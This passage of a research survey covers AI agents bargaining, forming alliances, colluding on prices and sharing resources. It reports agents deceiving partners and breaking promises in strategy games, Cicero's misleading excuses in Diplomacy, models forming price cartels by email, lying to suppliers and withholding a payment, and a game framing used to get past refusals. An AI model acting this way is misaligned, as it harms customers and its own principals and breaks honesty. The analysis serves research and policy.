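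An agent that pushes for the last dollar fails a principal who wants restraint, like the volunteer who preferred to be nice to his colleagues. Restraint imposed by the agent's supplier is harder to justify. If B's agent, supplied by Anthropic, stops at $60 when A would have paid $90, B loses $30 because of a policy it didn't choose, and may switch to a competitor's agent. A company that supplies both agents, as in Project Deal, also has a conflict of interest. A law firm would normally need both clients' informed consent to represent both sides of a deal, if the rules allowed it at all.

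A rule about conduct is easier to apply than a rule about results. Anyone with the transcript and the facts can check whether an agent lied about the bike, but they would need to know both sides' limits to check whether it took more than a fair share of the gain, and a good agent keeps its principal's limit secret.

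## Do AI agents form alliances, and do they keep them?

If two agents can't agree, each falls back on what it can get without a deal. Once there is a third agent, each can also look for another partner. Partners become replaceable, so B's agent has to consider that A's and C's agents may already be negotiating. Allies can also become rivals, as when two small suppliers join forces to drive a large one out of the market and are then each other's main competitors.

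A contest between two players leaves little room for alliances. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of language models fought simulated wars and could offer each other peace or a ceasefire. They accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefire offers. Peace gave each side 1 point and a win gave 3. If losing is worth nothing, a model should refuse peace whenever it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. When there are more players, one can benefit from helping a rival against another, even if only one player can win in the end.

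### Four players and one winner

*Cooperate to Compete*, a study by O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a game that creates this tension. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten make up four regions, and the other two control the diagonal routes between them. Each player secretly aims to hold two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones. Players don't know which is the case, and they see only the territories they hold or border.

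On each turn, a player adds troops and may attack. It may also open one private conversation of up to eight messages and place up to two troops on another player's territory to help that player. Nothing enforces agreements between players.

Forty people from the university played 82 games, each against three AI agents drawn from six models. The researchers then ran AI-only games from the same 82 starting positions. Four equal players would each win 25% of games. People won 41.5% of theirs, compared with 22.0% for the average agent and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model.

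To find out how much alliances mattered, O'Neill and colleagues changed one agent's behaviour and replayed the game from 162 starting positions. The unchanged agent won 22.2% of games. It won 12.3% when it could not negotiate with anyone, and 16.7% when it was told to choose one partner at the start and negotiate only with that partner. The first drop is statistically significant but the second is not (p = 0.10), so the experiment shows that being shut out of talks hurts an agent's chances, but doesn't establish that loyalty to one partner does. It also doesn't show that talks benefit players as a group, because one player's win is always a loss for the other three.

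### An alliance made, broken and remade

Alliances can change quickly, as they do in one of the AI-only games. On turn 3, Yellow hides from Blue that their goals conflict, and allies with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, Yellow betrays Green by persuading Blue to attack it. Blue then turns on Yellow. Yellow pretends to forgive Blue, renews the alliance and keeps receiving Blue's help. On turn 17, Yellow attacks Blue and wins the game.

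Yellow had good reason not to punish Blue's betrayal, because it still needed Blue's troops and had already set Blue against Green, its other ally. A player with few possible partners may have to take back one that cheats. Yellow's own last betrayal was safe because the game ended before Blue could respond.

### Deceiving a partner while keeping promises

The researchers chose that game as an illustration. The table shows how people and agents behaved across all the games from the 82 starting positions.

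| | Humans | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Negotiations involving deception | unknown | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

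People walked away from far more negotiations than agents did, though the paper gives two figures for how often people closed deals: 73.5% in its introduction and detailed results, and 83.5% in its main discussion. People also received between five and six promises of troops for each one they made, while the average agent made more promises than it received. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most generous of all and won about as often as people did, so a player can evidently promise a lot of help and still win.

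In their abstract, O'Neill and colleagues call humans significantly less reliable partners than AI agents. Their data support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between humans and the average agent is 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

Another language model checked for deception by reading each conversation together with the agent's private reasoning. People leave no record of their private reasoning, so there is no human rate for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than the average agent but also kept more of its agreements. An agent can do both by keeping its promises while hiding what it plans to do next. A partner that checks only whether past promises were kept would miss this kind of deception.

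### Telling an agent to bargain harder

The researchers also tried three instructions meant to help an agent win: to propose ambitious deals in its own favour, to ask for troops, and to deceive others when necessary.

| Change to one agent | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations involving deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
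| Bargain harder | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

The tougher bargainer closed 95.1% of its negotiations, about the same as before, so the other agents rarely responded to its demands by walking away. It also became more deceptive and less reliable, although its instructions did not mention lying. Its extra wins may therefore have come partly from deception and not only from better terms.

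Each of the three gains is statistically significant on its own. But the researchers tested five changes, including the ban on negotiating, and a strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. The smallest was 0.013. Harder bargaining probably helps in this game, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

This is still better evidence than Project Deal's finding of no clear benefit, because the researchers decided which agent got the instruction. But they changed only one of the four players, and if all four bargained harder, they could not all win more often.

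### Do agents settle into stable groups?

Even agents that never lie may keep changing partners. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied this with a hedonic game, in which agents care only about their own group. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, formed teams to answer questions. Each had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a team with k members was

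value = average of the team's best score in each skill − 0.15 × k^1.3

and the members shared it equally. The first part rewards members with different strengths. The second is the cost of coordination, which rises faster than the size of the team.

In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. To test for Nash stability, the researchers asked each agent whether it would prefer to be elsewhere. When simply asked which team they preferred, the agents reached a stable grouping in 41.8% of 400 episodes. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A more detailed prompt, which had them compare the teams' skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination overhead before choosing, raised it to 73.2%. With that prompt, the share of episodes that reached a stable grouping fell from 82.3% with four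 agents to 57.2% with ten.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a stable grouping exists, and that agents can find it reasonably fast, under four assumptions:

- Any two teams an agent could belong to are either worth the same to it or differ by at least a fixed gap.
- Every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all teams.
- Replacing a member with one who is at least as good at everything never lowers a team's value.
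- Agents reliably choose the better team unless the difference is very small, less than half the fixed gap.

The proof follows from the second assumption. Each move raises the total, and the total can't rise forever, so the moves must eventually stop. But the models did not meet the last assumption. The gap in this game was about 0.08, so they needed to tell apart teams whose values differed by 0.04, but they became unreliable when the difference was below roughly 0.14 to 0.22.

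A second theorem therefore relies on consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer to a repeated question. For the detailed prompt, the theorem predicts that at least 35% of episodes will be stable. The observed rate of 73.2% is well above that, but this is a weak test of the theorem because the researchers estimated one of its inputs from the same experiment.

The measured rates have a more basic problem. With the published skill scores, the formula gives each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 for working alone. Each member of the best possible pair gets only 0.19, and members of larger teams get even less. Every agent should therefore leave any team, and the only stable grouping is six agents working alone. Yet the teams in the experiment had 2.1 members on average.

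The researchers tested stability by asking agents what they preferred rather than calculating what they would earn, so an agent that is consistently wrong about its best option counts as stable. The 73.2% figure shows that careful prompting makes agents stop wanting to move, but not that their partners are worth keeping.

### Diplomacy after Cicero

Researchers have studied alliances between AI agents most closely in *Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game in which a player wins by controlling a majority of the 34 supply centres. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then they all reveal their moves at once. A player often needs another's support to take a territory, but promises of support aren't binding.

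In 2022 Meta's system Cicero became the first AI agent to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that its average score over 40 online games was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and planned Cicero's own moves. Another part, a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote messages to fit those plans.

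Cicero needed the human games because practice against itself was not enough. A program can in principle become unbeatable at a two-player game such as chess by playing copies of itself. In Diplomacy, the same training may teach it habits that work with its copies but alienate human allies. An earlier program trained this way played badly with people for that reason, even in a version of the game without messages.

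Cicero's designers made it largely honest about its planned moves, but their controls didn't cover its explanations for staying silent, so it could still mislead other players. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes this pattern in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to attack someone, a filter blocked any honest message that would have revealed the plan, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players frequently accepted this excuse, unless Cicero had already used it on them.

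Zijlstra also recalls being betrayed by Diplodocus, another Meta system, in the version of the game that forbids messages. Diplodocus entered one of his home territories, then made several moves whose only purpose was to support his units. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked. These are one expert's memories, so they show what the systems could do but not how often they did it.

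Cicero's success came mainly from strategy, so its record doesn't show that it was good at building alliances. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes about two dozen further games with people, in which Cicero consistently outplayed them but was poor at persuasion and deception. Among people, however, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that winners used more tactics such as reasoning, compliments and sharing information than losers did at every stage. This held even among players with the same number of supply centres, though players who plan well may simply have more to say.

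Cicero is now outdated in the sense that general-purpose models can play the full game without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, put various models in charge of France against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best. In a separate analysis of eight games per model, four models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises on average. The rate depended heavily on what they had promised:

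| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10% to 30% |
| Not attack, or help defend | 19% to 49% |
| Attack together | 60% to 78% |
| Support another player's unit | 66% to 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But the models may have broken some of these promises by mistake. An agent can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting a unit requires a precise order, and the models often got such orders wrong. Another language model decided which promises the agents had broken, and its answers sometimes changed when the researchers repeated the check.

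The same study gives some evidence that allies become obstacles. Most models rated their relationships with the other players lower as they gained territory. Alliances may also have held o3 back. It clearly outscored the model Kimi K2 when players could not send messages, but had no significant lead when they could send them. The researchers suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends, though they did not test this directly.

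Special training can still help agents play Diplomacy. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an agent that built up a library of reusable skills never fell below its three starting centres when it played Austria, while GPT-5.4 came close to elimination in 27% of its games. Both reached seven centres in their best games, far short of the 18 needed to win. Training can also change how agents seek allies. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that as models trained on Diplomacy, they increasingly based their alliance offers on a shared enemy.

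None of this shows that a newer system is better than Cicero at playing with people, because Duffy and colleagues ran no games against humans. Two later specialised systems, Richelieu and DipLLM, aimed at stronger play. Today's best models may well be better negotiators than Cicero, but confirming that would take a new league with human players.

### Mediators that draft a compromise

Some alliances fail to form because nobody proposes terms that enough members like. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, tested whether an AI mediator could write those terms. In their simulation, each agent had an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming and began as a coalition of one. The mediator then repeated four steps:

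1. It picked one coalition, and a second whose text was closest in meaning.
2. It asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined the two texts.
3. It chose the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, giving the larger coalition more weight.
4. Members of both coalitions voted, and those in favour formed a new coalition around the sentence.

The process ended once a coalition included a majority of all agents. The program compared texts by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distance between the lists.

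Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and the ideal texts of B and C are 2 units apart. The mediator finds a sentence 1 unit from each. The existing policy is 6 units from B's ideal and 8 from C's, so both accept the new sentence. Two of the three agents have now accepted, so the process stops without A voting on anything.

The best mediator needed 4.8 rounds on average to reach a majority. When GPT-3.5 wrote one sentence per round instead of ten, the mediator needed 7.5 rounds, and when it wrote random sentences, 41.8. Most of the improvement over random sentences therefore came from writing relevant ones, and a smaller part came from choosing among several drafts.

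Agreement was easier in this simulation than it would be among firms. An agent accepted any text it preferred to the existing policy, even if it ranked its own coalition's text higher. When a coalition also required a minimum number of its members to approve a move, some runs produced no majority within 10,000 rounds. The agents also voted honestly, and the mediator knew exactly what each one wanted, whereas firms' agents would have reason to hide their outside options from a mediator.

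A mediator could still help parties who mainly need workable wording. If A, B and C agree on how to split the money from a joint job but not on who pays when B's supply fails, the mediator could draft several clauses for them in seconds. Unlike a mediator with authority to act for them, it would not make them keep the agreement.

### From games to business partners

The games described here normally have one winner, so every alliance in them has to end, whereas firms can stay allied for years. Suppose an alliance with A is worth $10 a month to B, and B could make $25 once by breaking it. B would lose by breaking it with three months left, because it would give up $30, but would gain with two months left, when it would give up only $20. If A expects this, it has a reason to leave first. An alliance with no fixed end avoids the problem as long as both sides expect enough future business.

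Firms can also sign contracts with enforced penalties, which O'Neill and colleagues suggest adding to their game.

Alliances also depend on whether agents can recognize one another from earlier dealings. Cicero's opponents could not see usernames during a game, so they had little chance to warn one another about it. Firms can check a partner's record, although the models in *CoopEval* made poor use of such information.

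Instructions may matter as much as incentives. The agents in *Cooperate to Compete* were told that only one player could win and that deals were not binding, and they started conversations with a command called "collude". A firm that wanted to keep its customers would instruct its agent differently. The rates of deception and broken promises in games are therefore poor estimates of the rates in trade, and are probably too high for partners that expect to deal with each other again.

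Real stakes can also make betrayal more tempting. A player that loses a game can start another, but a firm might break an alliance to avoid bankruptcy, or because one deal is worth more than all its future business with a partner. An owner could also use a game setting to get around a model's refusals. O'Neill and colleagues warn that models deceived and betrayed others in their game even though they would refuse direct requests to do so.

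The agents' readiness to agree is more likely to carry over. They closed about 94% of negotiations even though they knew a partner could break its word, and they kept agreeing when one player became more demanding. An owner can limit the damage by having the agent get a second offer before committing to an alliance and withhold resources until the partner has delivered something in return.

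## When does a coalition of agents harm outsiders or its own principals?

Agents that agree easily can also make agreements that harm outsiders or their own principals. B and C's floor price for electricity harms A, the buyer. The platform where the firms trade could favour its own agent and block A's, leaving A with no seller at any price. B's agent could also harm B, its own principal. If it runs on the same model as A's agent and favours its own kind, it might sell to A's agent for $25 when A would have paid $60.

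### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppliers that can replace one another earn more as a bloc, but each could earn still more by undercutting the others. Nothing stops them from doing so if they sell only once, but if they sell repeatedly, one supplier's price cut can lead the others to cut theirs later.

Economists often study this in a market with two sellers. Each unit costs a seller $1, and the seller with the lower price attracts more customers but not all of them. If each sets its best price given the other's, both end up charging about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. The table shows each seller's profit per period.

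| Prices | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| Seller 1 cuts to $1.66, seller 2 stays at $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 |

By undercutting, seller 1 gains $7.4 once. If seller 2 responds by charging $1.47 from then on, seller 1 can do no better than charge the same, and it earns $11.5 less in every later period. With a discount factor of d, the weight a seller gives to a gain one period later, those losses are worth

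11.5 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 11.5 × d / (1 − d)

This is more than $7.4 whenever d is above 0.39. At d = 0.9 the losses are over $100, so undercutting is a bad idea.

The sellers don't have to communicate. Each only has to expect the other to respond to a price cut, and the threat of dropping to $1.47 is believable because that is the most profitable price when the rival charges it too. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Fast software makes it easier, since a seller that undercuts a rival checking prices every minute gains only a minute of extra profit. But it is also an equilibrium for both sellers to always charge $1.47, so the theory shows that high prices can last without predicting that agents will reach them.

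### Language models as price-setters

The first experiments used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two such programs can settle on high prices. But these programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models come ready to use, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested them in the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

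Two firms each had an agent running on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They could leave notes for themselves but could not write to each other. Nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a program. They were instructed to maximise their firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude.

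One prompt told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other reminded them that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder, prices averaged $1.69 and profits $28.6 in the last 50 periods. With the first prompt, prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

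The agents already knew what was in the reminder. When asked whether a lower price sells more, agents with either prompt said yes every time. The wording seems to have changed what they focused on, since agents without the reminder wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers rewound the market and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

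This makes prompts hard to regulate. When Fish and colleagues told agents in the prompt to prefer early profits, and reminded them that this should make sellers readier to undercut, the average price hardly changed, and the agents expressed concern about price wars more often than before. Asking the model doesn't reveal the problem either, since GPT-4 assured a user that it would never help form a cartel.

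Newer models do this too. In February 2026 the researchers reran the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged $1.79 and profits $27.2. Buyers' agents can likewise harm a seller by keeping bids low. In repeated auctions between two bidders who valued an item equally, agents that were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents that were reminded that higher bids win more often.

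### Is anyone enforcing the high prices?

A high price is a cartel price only if someone would punish a seller for cutting it. Otherwise, both sellers may be setting it by mistake. Fish and colleagues found that when a competitor cut its price by a dollar, GPT-4 agents with the first prompt cut theirs by about 10 cents in the next period, which they consider consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that even a seller interested only in today's profit would cut its price by 29 to 44 cents, so the agents' response is too weak to show that they were punishing anyone.

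Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like results. Most of the other models seemed to follow rules of thumb. Some priced differently relative to the competitive level when every money amount was multiplied by ten, which should make no difference to a strategic seller.

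The researchers also trained small models by reinforcement learning, and what the models learned depended on their training partner:

- Against copies of themselves, they learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one.
- Against a rival that copied their last price, they learned to keep prices high but never to punish.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting, they learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

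Two agents that had learned never to punish undercutting could still earn cartel profits because neither tried it. Customers pay the same whether or not the price is enforced, but an unenforced price should collapse as soon as one seller tries a lower one. Fish and colleagues found a hint of this when an agent with the undercutting reminder earned more than a competitor without it.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that tuning agents' prompts for profit led them to collude rather than undercut each other. As the prompts evolved, prices became steadier, profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and the behaviour carried over to new markets. A company could end up with a collusive prompt just by keeping whichever version earned most.

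Collusion also gets harder with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents instructed to be patient:

| Number of sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

When the same study had language models compete against Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. Impatient agents also priced competitively, which seems to contradict Fish and colleagues, but this study gave agents an explicit discount factor instead of a vague preference for early profit.

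### Cartels by email

Agents that can write to each other can coordinate openly instead of through hints. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. In the Arena version of the test, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that in an early cartel, Claude raised the price of bottled water to $3 and wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

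Models differ in their willingness to collude. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every cartel, Claude Opus 4.8 joined when invited, and GPT-5.5 never joined. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal but later considered proposing it anyway.

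Such an agreement may not hold, as a July 2026 game shows. Every model was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut initially saved customers one cent a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200 (balances from TechFeed).

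The newest results are more encouraging. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time (Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026)). Neither of its two rivals colluded either, though all three models still lied to suppliers. The change was seen in only four games, but it suggests that developers can reduce collusion between versions.

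### Would it happen in a real market?

These experiments leave out much of what makes cartels hard to sustain, such as new competitors, changing costs and customers who look elsewhere. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple, although their results held when they added random changes in demand or gave one firm a better product. Models may also behave worse when they treat a situation as a simulation in which nobody will get hurt. Fable 5 justified withholding a payment on the grounds that the customers were part of the simulation.

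Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. We would expect this if the software softened competition, but it is harder to explain if the software only helped each station understand its customers. Fish and colleagues also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have become better at judging what customers would pay. The petrol stations used older software, so we can't tell from either finding how much language models would add.

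The risk of collusion is probably highest where two or three sellers can see each other's prices and change their own often, as petrol stations can. The evidence that language models tacitly collude in markets with dozens of sellers is weak. Buyers' agents could make collusion harder by comparing more sellers, provided they look beyond the first offer.

### Shutting an agent out

A group can also harm outsiders by controlling something they need. *Delegation Rights* describes a three-way bargain in which the user, the agent's supplier and the platform divide their gain by the Shapley value. Suppose the three can create $120 of value together. The user and the platform can create $60 without the agent, because the user can do everything by hand. The platform and the agent's supplier can create $30 without this user's work setting up the agent, by building an assistant into the site.

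If the platform may block the agent, the user and the supplier can create nothing without the platform's cooperation. Suppose they can create $30 without that cooperation if the user has a protected right to delegate.

| | Platform may block the agent | User has a right to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| User and supplier without the platform | $0 | $30 |
| User's share of the $120 | $40 | $45 |
| Supplier's share | $25 | $30 |
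| Platform's share | $55 | $45 |

The right to block is worth $10 to the platform even if it never blocks anyone. If talks fail and the platform blocks the agent, the value created falls from $120 to $60.

The rule also affects what the parties do before they bargain. Suppose the supplier could spend $5 adapting its agent to the site. This would add $12 to what all three can create together, $3 to what the supplier and the platform can create, and, if the law protects delegation, $6 to what the user and the supplier can create. By the Shapley formula, the supplier's share rises by

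- (2 × 12 + 3) / 6 = $4.50 if the platform may block the agent
- (2 × 12 + 3 + 6) / 6 = $5.50 if the user has a right to delegate

So the supplier makes a worthwhile investment only if the user has the right. This is the hold-up problem again, with the platform as the customer who can renegotiate once the machine is ready. The user has the same reason not to spend time setting up the agent.

In the model, the platform's incentive to invest hardly changes, because what the user and the supplier can do alone doesn't depend on the platform's quality. This assumption is doubtful, since an agent working inside an account relies on the platform's servers and security whether or not the platform cooperates. If the agent can use them without the platform's consent, the platform may invest less in them.

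Platforms can also have good reasons to block agents, which may leak private data, overload a site or make fraud harder to detect. The supplier pays the full cost of preventing such harm but receives only a third of the benefit, so it will do too little. The danger is greater in a messaging app, where an agent reads what other people wrote, than in an online shop.

*Delegation Rights* therefore proposes certification. A platform would have to admit an agent that meets a published standard for things such as user authorisation, activity logs and data protection, and could refuse any other. The paper's simulation, which uses invented values, gives these results:

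| Rule | Supplier's investment | Share of the best possible value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Platform may block any agent | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User may delegate to any agent | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Platform must admit certified agents | 1.96 | 9.5% |

In this model, a right to delegate does little by itself, and certification appears to do much more. But the model treats an agent's safety and its usefulness as one quantity, so a supplier that spends more to meet the safety standard automatically gets a more useful agent. Nearly all the gain from certification comes from that extra usefulness rather than from preventing harm. If safety measures only made the agent safer, certification would look much less attractive.

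The model's 9.5% loss under certification assumes that testing and monitoring are free. If they cost more than about 8% of the best possible value, simply letting users delegate would be better. The standard also has to be about right, since certification beat both other rules over only 17% of the range tested. At the best standard, suppliers might need a subsidy to take part. A platform that controlled the standard could also set it too high for any competitor's agent to pass.

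### Agents that favour other agents

An agent can harm its own principal by being too generous to another agent. The clearest experimental evidence comes from studies of how models judge text, not how they bargain. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to rate their own writing above comparable writing by others, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between items, such as products, described either by a person or by a language model. The models chose the machine-described items more often than people did.

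A shopping agent with this bias costs its user money. Suppose A's agent buys a block of electricity for $60 when an identical block is available for $55, because the first seller's description was written by a similar model. A loses $5, even though the agent was not trying to help the seller. Sellers would then have a reason to write their descriptions with the model their customers' agents use, and those who write their own would lose sales. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit such biases. These strategies leave shoppers worse off even without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

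There is much less evidence that agents deliberately work together against their principals. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes an incident in which agents that identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI shared answers to their tasks in a way their developers had not intended. These agents seem to have had the same owner, so the incident is little help in judging whether an agent would sacrifice its own principal's interests to help another principal's agent.

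An experiment could test whether an agent favours copies of itself by giving it the same offers from a counterpart described as a person, a different model or a copy. If it conceded more to the copy, its principal would get worse terms as a result. The researchers would also need to check how they reward the agents, because if both owners judge their agents by the number of deals closed, each agent can improve the other's record by accepting bad terms, even if it has no preference for copies of itself.

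### What the law covers

Competition law in the United States and Europe prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still require some contact or coordination between firms. A seller that merely watches its competitors' prices and responds to them generally breaks no law, partly for the practical reason that a court can hardly order a shop to ignore what the shop next door charges.

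If two companies' agents agreed on a minimum price by email, as in the vending tests, prosecutors could point to an agreement, though the companies might still argue that they had never authorised it. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment are a harder case because they exchanged no messages. The owners of such agents could act in good faith, without knowing that the agents were keeping prices high.

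Recent cases and rules deal mostly with software that competitors share. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' current confidential data to set rents. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that all licensed one vendor's pricing software, because the licences did not in themselves restrain competition. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt its prices.

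None of this clearly covers separate agents that only watch public prices. American officials have nonetheless warned companies not to use their software as an excuse. "'The model did it' is not compliance", Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

### What could be done, and at what cost

Regulators could require companies to test pricing agents before using them. Tran and Yu's method can distinguish an agent that punishes price cuts from one that just prices badly, which can't be done from past prices alone. But testers need access to the agent and a realistic copy of its market. Commercial models are also hard to test because their answers vary. Models called through OpenAI's service gave the same answer in two identical copies of a market only 23% to 45% of the time. A company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed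 the model or the prompt.

Slowing price changes would make undercutting more profitable. In the two-seller example, if each seller could change its price only once every ten periods, an undercutter would keep its extra profit for all ten. The discount factor needed to sustain the high price would rise from 0.39 to 0.91. But sellers would also be unable to react quickly to anything else, so a shop could not mark down food about to spoil.

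A ban on messages between competitors' agents would stop cartels like those in the vending tests, but not tacit collusion. It could also block useful deals. For example, two electricity suppliers that compete for small customers may need to talk to take on a job that neither could handle alone. A narrower rule could let them discuss that job but not their other prices, and require them to keep the messages for inspectors.

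Developers can also train models to refuse to join cartels, as Opus 5.5 did. This costs regulators nothing, but a firm that wants a cartel can switch to a model that will join one. Models that refuse will spread more easily if companies expect to be penalized for what their agents agree to.

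## Can agents share a resource that can run out?

The restraint that lets a cartel harm its customers can also keep users from exhausting a shared resource. A *common-pool resource* is one that many users can draw on, but whatever one takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries and groundwater are the classic examples. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds compute budgets, bandwidth and memory as examples for AI agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many users' assistants calling the same online service, which slows down for everyone if too many call it heavily. It also notes that AI companies' crawlers, which download web pages as training data, have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

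An online service recovers as soon as the load drops, but a fish stock or an energy reserve may not, because it regrows from whatever is left.

Suppose five agents draw on a stock of 100 units. At the end of each month the remaining stock doubles, but it can't exceed 100. If each agent takes 10 units a month, 50 remain and double back to 100, so the agents can go on forever. If each tries to take 12, the stock runs out in the third month:

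| Month | Stock at start | Taken | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

By then each agent has 32 units, compared with 30 if they had all shown restraint. One month later, restraint would have put them ahead, with 40 units each. Taking too little is also wasteful. If each agent took 8 units a month, the 60 left could grow only to 100, and the group would give up 10 units a month with no benefit.

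### How much patience restraint requires

Suppose k of the five agents act as one, and the others keep taking 10 each. The others take 50 − 10k in total, which leaves 50 + 10k. The coalition can grab all of that once and end the resource, or take 10k every month. With a discount factor of d, the monthly takings are worth

10k × (1 + d + d² + …) = 10k / (1 − d)

This is at least 50 + 10k whenever d is at least 5 / (5 + k).

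| Agents acting as one | Grab everything, once | Restraint, every month | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 90 | 40 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

When one of five agents acts alone and leaves 50 units in the pool, the other four get most of the regrowth. If all five act as one, they keep all of it, so they need less patience. With n agents, one acting alone needs a discount factor of at least n / (n + k), which is 0.985 when n is 64.

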